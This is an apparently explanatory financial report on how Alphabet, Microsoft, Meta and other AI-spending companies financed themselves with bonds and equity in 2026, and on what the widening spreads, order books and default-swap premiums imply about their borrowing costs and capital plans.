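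The extra 35 basis points cost Alphabet $3.5 million a year for every $1 billion of 40-year debt. If the 40-year bonds made up a tenth of the sale, or $2.5 billion, the company pays about $8.8 million more a year than it would have at February's spread, which adds up to $350 million over the life of the bonds.

Outlook Business (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Alphabet opened the sale with concessions of up to 40 basis points over its existing debt. If the 40-year bonds carried the full 40, Alphabet's older long bonds were trading at a spread of about 115 basis points, and the final concession was about 15. In that case, more than half of the increase since February came before Alphabet offered the new bonds.

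### How a large order book fits with a higher price

The peak of an order book measures demand at the banks' opening spread, not at the final one. Suppose investors would actually buy $15 billion of Alphabet's long and short bonds at February's spreads, $25 billion at spreads 35 basis points wider, and $40 billion at spreads 60 basis points wider. The banks open at the widest spreads, where demand is strongest and funds also inflate their orders, so the book could easily reach $115 billion. But Alphabet can sell the full $25 billion only if spreads are at least 35 basis points wider than in February, and the size of the book doesn't show that it could have borrowed at February's spreads.

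Insurance broker Aon's bond sale in September drew $65 billion of orders for $13.5 billion of bonds, or 4.8 times the amount on offer, compared with 4.6 times for Alphabet's sale in August. Aon's banks cut the spread on its 30-year bonds by 35 basis points during the sale, while Alphabet's banks cut the spread on its longest bonds by 25. Although demand for the two sales was similar, BNY, the custody bank, singled out Alphabet's for its large concession.

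### What the new bonds did to the old ones

Alphabet's August sale included $3.5 billion of notes due in 2031 with a coupon of 4.875%, according to *4,875% Kupon* (2026), a German market report. The company already had notes due the same year that paid 4.1%. Because buyers could get more interest from the new notes, the old ones had to trade at about $97 per $100 of face value to offer the same yield.

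The concession caused only part of that $3 discount, because Treasury yields had also risen since Alphabet sold the older notes. Its effect is easier to see on long bonds. With a duration of 15, holders of Alphabet's older 40-year bonds lost about 2.3% if the yield on those bonds rose by 15 basis points to match the yield on the new ones.

By November 2 the 4.1% notes had fallen to $95.43, which implies a yield of roughly 5.3% (Kitson, 2026, *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow*). Higher Treasury yields probably explain much of the further fall.

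### Secrecy and advance warning

Technology companies' new bonds had been losing value almost as soon as investors bought them. Normally, spreads on about two-thirds of new US investment-grade bonds narrow in the first few days. Spreads on Amazon's ten-year bonds from July instead widened by up to 7 basis points in their first week, and spreads on Nvidia's by about 5, according to Bloomberg data in 李's *AI债务狂潮遭遇“消化不良”* (2026), a Chinese news report. John Servidea, co-head of investment-grade finance at JPMorgan, thought the market could absorb the bonds eventually, but not without difficulty at this size and speed.

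Banks tried several remedies. Some asked investors before a sale what price they would accept. On a $12.5 billion bond for a Meta data center in Texas, sold by an entity linked to the investment firm BlackRock, the banks gave more of the bonds to pension funds and insurers and fewer to short-term traders. Spreads narrowed soon after the sale, although orders had been below average. The borrower paid a larger concession to get this stability.

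Banks also stopped including very large technology sales in their weekly forecasts of new bonds. Mariya Entina, a portfolio manager at DoubleLine, said that a bank preparing a $20 billion sale doesn't want to advertise it, because investors might sell similar bonds first.

Alphabet, by contrast, told investors through its banks that it planned to sell bonds in the US market twice a year, and that the August sale would be its last there in 2026. If fund managers believed this, they could buy without fearing that Alphabet would sell more dollar bonds in September.

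Both approaches make sense for the company using them, but a bank that hides one sale may get a better price for it and leave buyers more suspicious afterwards. Nick Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors said that surprise bond sales only months after previous ones could undermine investors' confidence and raise the compensation they ask for. *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, Risk.net, 2026) similarly reported that credit strategists complained that companies gave too little warning of their borrowing.

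### The extra price of being an AI borrower

By September, investors were treating AI companies as a separate part of the market. Spreads were about 115 basis points for AI-related borrowers and 78 for investment-grade companies as a whole, according to Goldman Sachs data in *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a September 22 Reuters story carried by KSL.

In July the average technology bond paid only 7 basis points more than the market. Goldman's figure two months later was about five times that, but the two aren't directly comparable because Goldman's group of AI borrowers is narrower than the technology sector. AI companies have also sold unusually long bonds, which carry wider spreads whoever issues them. Bonds of more than ten years made up 32% of technology companies' sales in 2026, compared with an average of 19% since 2024, according to UBS research in 董's *AI发债潮仍在继续*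 (2026).

Comparisons between companies with similar ratings are more convincing. Lon Erickson of Thornburg Investment Management told Reuters that bonds from Meta and Alphabet had consistently traded at wider spreads than those of similarly rated companies. Russell Brownback of BlackRock said some AI borrowers with AA ratings were paying spreads closer to those of BBB companies.

Portfolio managers told Reuters they were concerned about the volume of borrowing and not knowing when more would come, rather than about default. Erickson said many investors preferred to keep some cash so they could buy later if spreads widened further. This is sensible for each fund, but it also reduces current demand for bonds, which helps widen spreads further.

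Some large investors were also reaching their limits for single companies. Loren Moran of Wellington Management said these investors were counting bonds from data center financing vehicles towards the limit for the technology company behind them. For example, a $10 billion fund that may lend at most 2% of its money to Meta has a limit of $200 million. If it owns $160 million of Meta's own bonds, counting another $50 million of bonds from a Meta data center puts it over the limit, and it can't buy more Meta bonds at any price.

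### Microsoft borrows for the first time in nine years

Microsoft joined the borrowing boom on October 29, selling $25 billion of bonds in ten parts, its first US investment-grade bond sale since 2017. Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson are the only listed American companies with the top rating from both Moody's and S&P. Investors ordered more than four times the amount on offer, according to *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026).

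Microsoft didn't need the money urgently. Azhar (2026) reported in *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* that the company still expected positive free cash flow for the financial year to June 2027, while the other hyperscalers were using up cash. Chief financial officer Amy Hood had said the day before that Microsoft would raise outside money when the terms were attractive, to preserve its cash flow and flexibility.

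Microsoft paid spreads of 45 basis points on its five-year bonds, 65 on the ten-year and 95 on the 30-year, according to *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026). Nvidia had paid 65 on its 30-year bonds four months earlier, in June, so Microsoft paid 30 basis points more despite having the best possible credit rating.

An older Microsoft bond, due in 2057, was trading at a spread of 74 basis points that week, up about 15 since the start of October. The new 30-year bonds paid 21 basis points more, but not all of the difference was a concession. The older bond has a coupon of 4.5%, and its yield of 6.07% implies a price of about $78 per $100 of face value. In a bankruptcy its owner could claim the full $100, so some investors accept a slightly lower yield on it.

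The new bonds traded 2 to 3 basis points wider the next day, after disappointing results from Amazon and Intel. On a 30-year bond, that is a loss of about 0.4% at most, much less than SpaceX's buyers suffered in June.

Higher Treasury yields, rather than wider spreads, had made Microsoft's borrowing more expensive. In 2017 it sold $4 billion of ten-year notes at 85 basis points over Treasuries, with a coupon of 3.3%. Its new ten-year notes have a spread of 65 basis points and a coupon of 5.55%. If Microsoft uses them to replace the old notes, which fall due in February 2027, it will pay $90 million more a year in interest on that $4 billion.

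### Meta sells shares, then bonds

On October 26, Meta followed Alphabet's example from June and announced plans to raise up to $95 billion in equity, according to Reuters' *Meta to raise up to $95 billion in equity* (2026). The company then increased its sale of ordinary shares from $22.5 billion to $25 billion, which took the total to $97.5 billion.

| Part of the plan | Amount | When Meta gets the money |
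|---|---|---|
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $12.5bn | Soon after the sale |
| Ordinary shares | $25bn | By November 19, 2027 |
| At-the-market program | up to $60bn | After new non-voting shares begin trading, expected in early 2027 |

Meta sold the ordinary shares through forward agreements. Two banks arranged to sell 40 million shares to investors at $625 each and could borrow existing shares to do so. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026), Meta will receive about $24.9 billion before expenses, but only when it settles the agreements. Unlike an at-the-market program, this arrangement protects Meta, and therefore its lenders, from most of the effect of a later fall in its share price.

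The equity made more difference to Meta's finances than the June sale had made to Alphabet's. At the end of September, Meta's $82.45 billion of cash and marketable securities exceeded its $80.92 billion of long-term debt by only $1.5 billion. The preferred stock alone raises that margin to about $14 billion before any further spending, and the forward sale would raise it to about $39 billion.

S&P lowered its outlook on Meta's AA- rating from stable to negative on October 30, a warning that a downgrade had become more likely. Meta's free cash flow had fallen to −$2.12 billion in the third quarter, from $10.63 billion a year earlier, and it had committed to about $825 billion of future spending. Moody's kept its outlook at stable and expected Meta to keep holding more cash than debt.

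Almost immediately after selling preferred stock, Meta sold $15 billion of dollar bonds on November 3, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026), and €9 billion of euro bonds the next day. The two bond sales raised about $25.1 billion, twice as much as the preferred stock. Like Alphabet, Meta followed a share sale with more debt, as Anthony Woodside had predicted in June.

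Meta's longest dollar bonds had a high yield for a company with its rating. DoNews' *Meta发行150亿美元优先票据，AI融资成本上升* (2026), an automatically generated news item, reports a spread of 220 basis points and a yield of 7.5% on the 30-year bonds. Microsoft's sale supports those numbers. Its 30-year bonds had a coupon of 6.25% and a spread of 95 basis points, which implies a Treasury yield of about 5.3%. Adding 220 basis points to that gives 7.5%.

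| Date of sale | Borrower | S&P rating | Length | Spread over Treasuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Alphabet | AA+ | 40 years | 95 |
| June 23 | SpaceX | BBB | 30 years | 175 |
| August 6 | Alphabet | AA+ | 40 years | 130 |
| October 29 | Microsoft | AAA | 30 years | 95 |
| November 3 | Meta | AA- | 30 years | 220 |

Meta paid 45 basis points more than SpaceX had paid in June, although S&P rates Meta five steps higher. SpaceX's own 30-year spread had climbed to about 238 basis points by the middle of July, so the difference doesn't mean investors thought Meta was the riskier company. But it shows how far the pricing of long-term AI debt had diverged from what credit ratings would suggest.

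Default swaps on weaker borrowers had also become more expensive. In late October the five-year premium was 116 basis points for Meta and about 275 for Oracle, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), citing Bloomberg. In July the premiums had been 76 and 189. Assuming lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, the October premiums imply that the chance of default within five years is at most 9% for Meta and 20% for Oracle.

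### Two euro bonds in one week

On November 2, two days before Meta's euro sale, Alphabet sold €6 billion of bonds in seven parts. Its shares had fallen almost 19% in October, and it had lost about $500 billion of market value in a single day after its third-quarter results. Orders for the bonds still exceeded €17 billion, or 2.8 times the amount on offer, the same ratio as in May. Alphabet's older 4.1% dollar notes held steady on the day of the sale.

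Meta's €9 billion sale drew €53 billion of orders, a record for a European corporate bond. The brewer AB InBev had set the previous record of €31 billion in 2016.

Meta attracted three times as many orders as Alphabet despite its lower ratings, in large part because it paid more. *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* (Ehsan, 2026) puts Meta's spreads over euro swap rates, a common benchmark, at 1.39 to 1.50 times Alphabet's on bonds of similar maturity. Meta paid 263 basis points on bonds due in 2044, and Alphabet paid 185 on bonds due in 2045. These spreads aren't directly comparable with spreads over Treasuries. Meta had also never sold euro bonds before, so many European funds probably had plenty of room under their limits.

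Meta paid a spread of 333 basis points on its longest euro bonds, due in 2065. If lenders recovered 40 cents on the euro after a default, that spread would cover the expected loss from a default risk of about 5.5% a year. Meta's AA- rating implies a much lower risk, so default risk probably accounts for only a small part of the spread.

Alphabet returned to the bond market on November 19, raising C$6 billion (about $4.2 billion) in four parts, according to Reuters' *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026). Moody's and S&P kept their stable outlooks on the company.

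Neither November sale broke Alphabet's August promise, which covered only the US market. The promise limited the supply of Alphabet bonds to dollar investors but not the company's total debt, and Alphabet borrowed again within three months.

### How much did the hyperscalers borrow?

Published totals for hyperscalers' bond sales in 2026 seem to conflict. The Next Web reported about $194 billion by the end of July. Atkins gives only $182 billion by the end of October, although Alphabet and Microsoft had borrowed another $50 billion by then.

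| Total for 2026 | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $194bn | January to July | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, probably in all currencies |
| More than $200bn | To early August | The same four plus Nvidia and SpaceX, in dollars |
| $182bn | To October 29 | The five hyperscalers, in the US market |
| More than $313bn | To late October | Hyperscalers and data center developers |

Atkins's total of $182 billion is the sum of the dollar bonds sold by Amazon ($62 billion), Alphabet ($45 billion), and Meta, Microsoft and Oracle ($25 billion each). The comparable totals were $93.3 billion in 2025 and less than $17 billion in 2024. The sum also shows that Oracle had sold dollar bonds only once, as it had promised in February.

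The Next Web reported that the January-to-July total was nearly 80% higher than a year earlier, but that is harder to accept. An 80% increase implies an earlier total of about $108 billion, which fits the whole of 2025 much better than its first seven months, because the hyperscalers did most of their 2025 borrowing from September onward.

The five companies borrowed at least $267 billion in 2026, including November's sales and the bonds in other currencies. In July, UBS had forecast that hyperscalers would borrow $275 billion to $285 billion. It had also expected Microsoft and Meta to borrow more in the second half of the year, and both did.

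### Did more expensive borrowing slow anyone's spending?

As of early December, no hyperscaler appears to have cut spending because of borrowing costs. The clearest evidence is the plans the companies gave with their third-quarter results.

| Company | Earlier plan for capital spending | Plan in autumn 2026 | Third-quarter free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $180bn–$190bn (June) | $195bn–$205bn | −$9.1bn |
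| Meta | $130bn–$145bn | $135bn–$145bn | −$2.1bn |
| Microsoft | $190bn (April, for calendar 2026) | About $170bn | Positive |

Microsoft's lower figure may not be a cut. Atkins describes it as a projection for the fiscal year, so the two numbers may cover different months. Microsoft's behavior also doesn't suggest that lenders had made it cautious. It had spent more than $50 billion in the latest quarter alone and told investors that spending would accelerate the following year.

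Alphabet left its range unchanged from July, but the payments that had not yet begun on leases it had signed rose to $130.5 billion, from $85.2 billion at the end of June. If borrowing costs had changed its plans, the effect would probably have appeared first in new contracts, because the company can't easily cancel data centers it is already building.

Alphabet could ignore the increase because it was small relative to its profits. Even if every part of the August sale had cost 35 basis points more than in February, the extra interest would be $87.5 million a year, or about five hours of operating income at Alphabet's second-quarter rate.

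A $10 billion data center half financed with debt would have to earn another $17.5 million a year, less than 0.2% of its cost, to cover the wider spread.

The companies were also raising much more than they immediately needed. Between August and November, Alphabet borrowed about $36 billion, four times its cash shortfall for the third quarter. Meta raised roughly $38 billion from bonds and preferred stock within two weeks, after a quarterly shortfall of $2.1 billion. The companies would have had little reason to raise money early at these prices if they expected to spend less in 2027.

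Higher borrowing costs may still have made some plans smaller, and they matter more to weaker borrowers. A yield of 7.5% for 30 years is a real expense even for Meta, because much of the equipment it buys will wear out within six years. Among the hyperscalers, lenders are most likely to force a change at Oracle, which has default swaps at about 275 basis points and a rating one step above junk. UBS expected Oracle to sell no more bonds in 2026 but thought it might arrange more financing off its balance sheet.

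Goldman Sachs expects borrowing to rise despite the higher price. In September it forecast that hyperscalers would sell a record $420 billion of debt in 2027, 60% more than its estimate for 2026.
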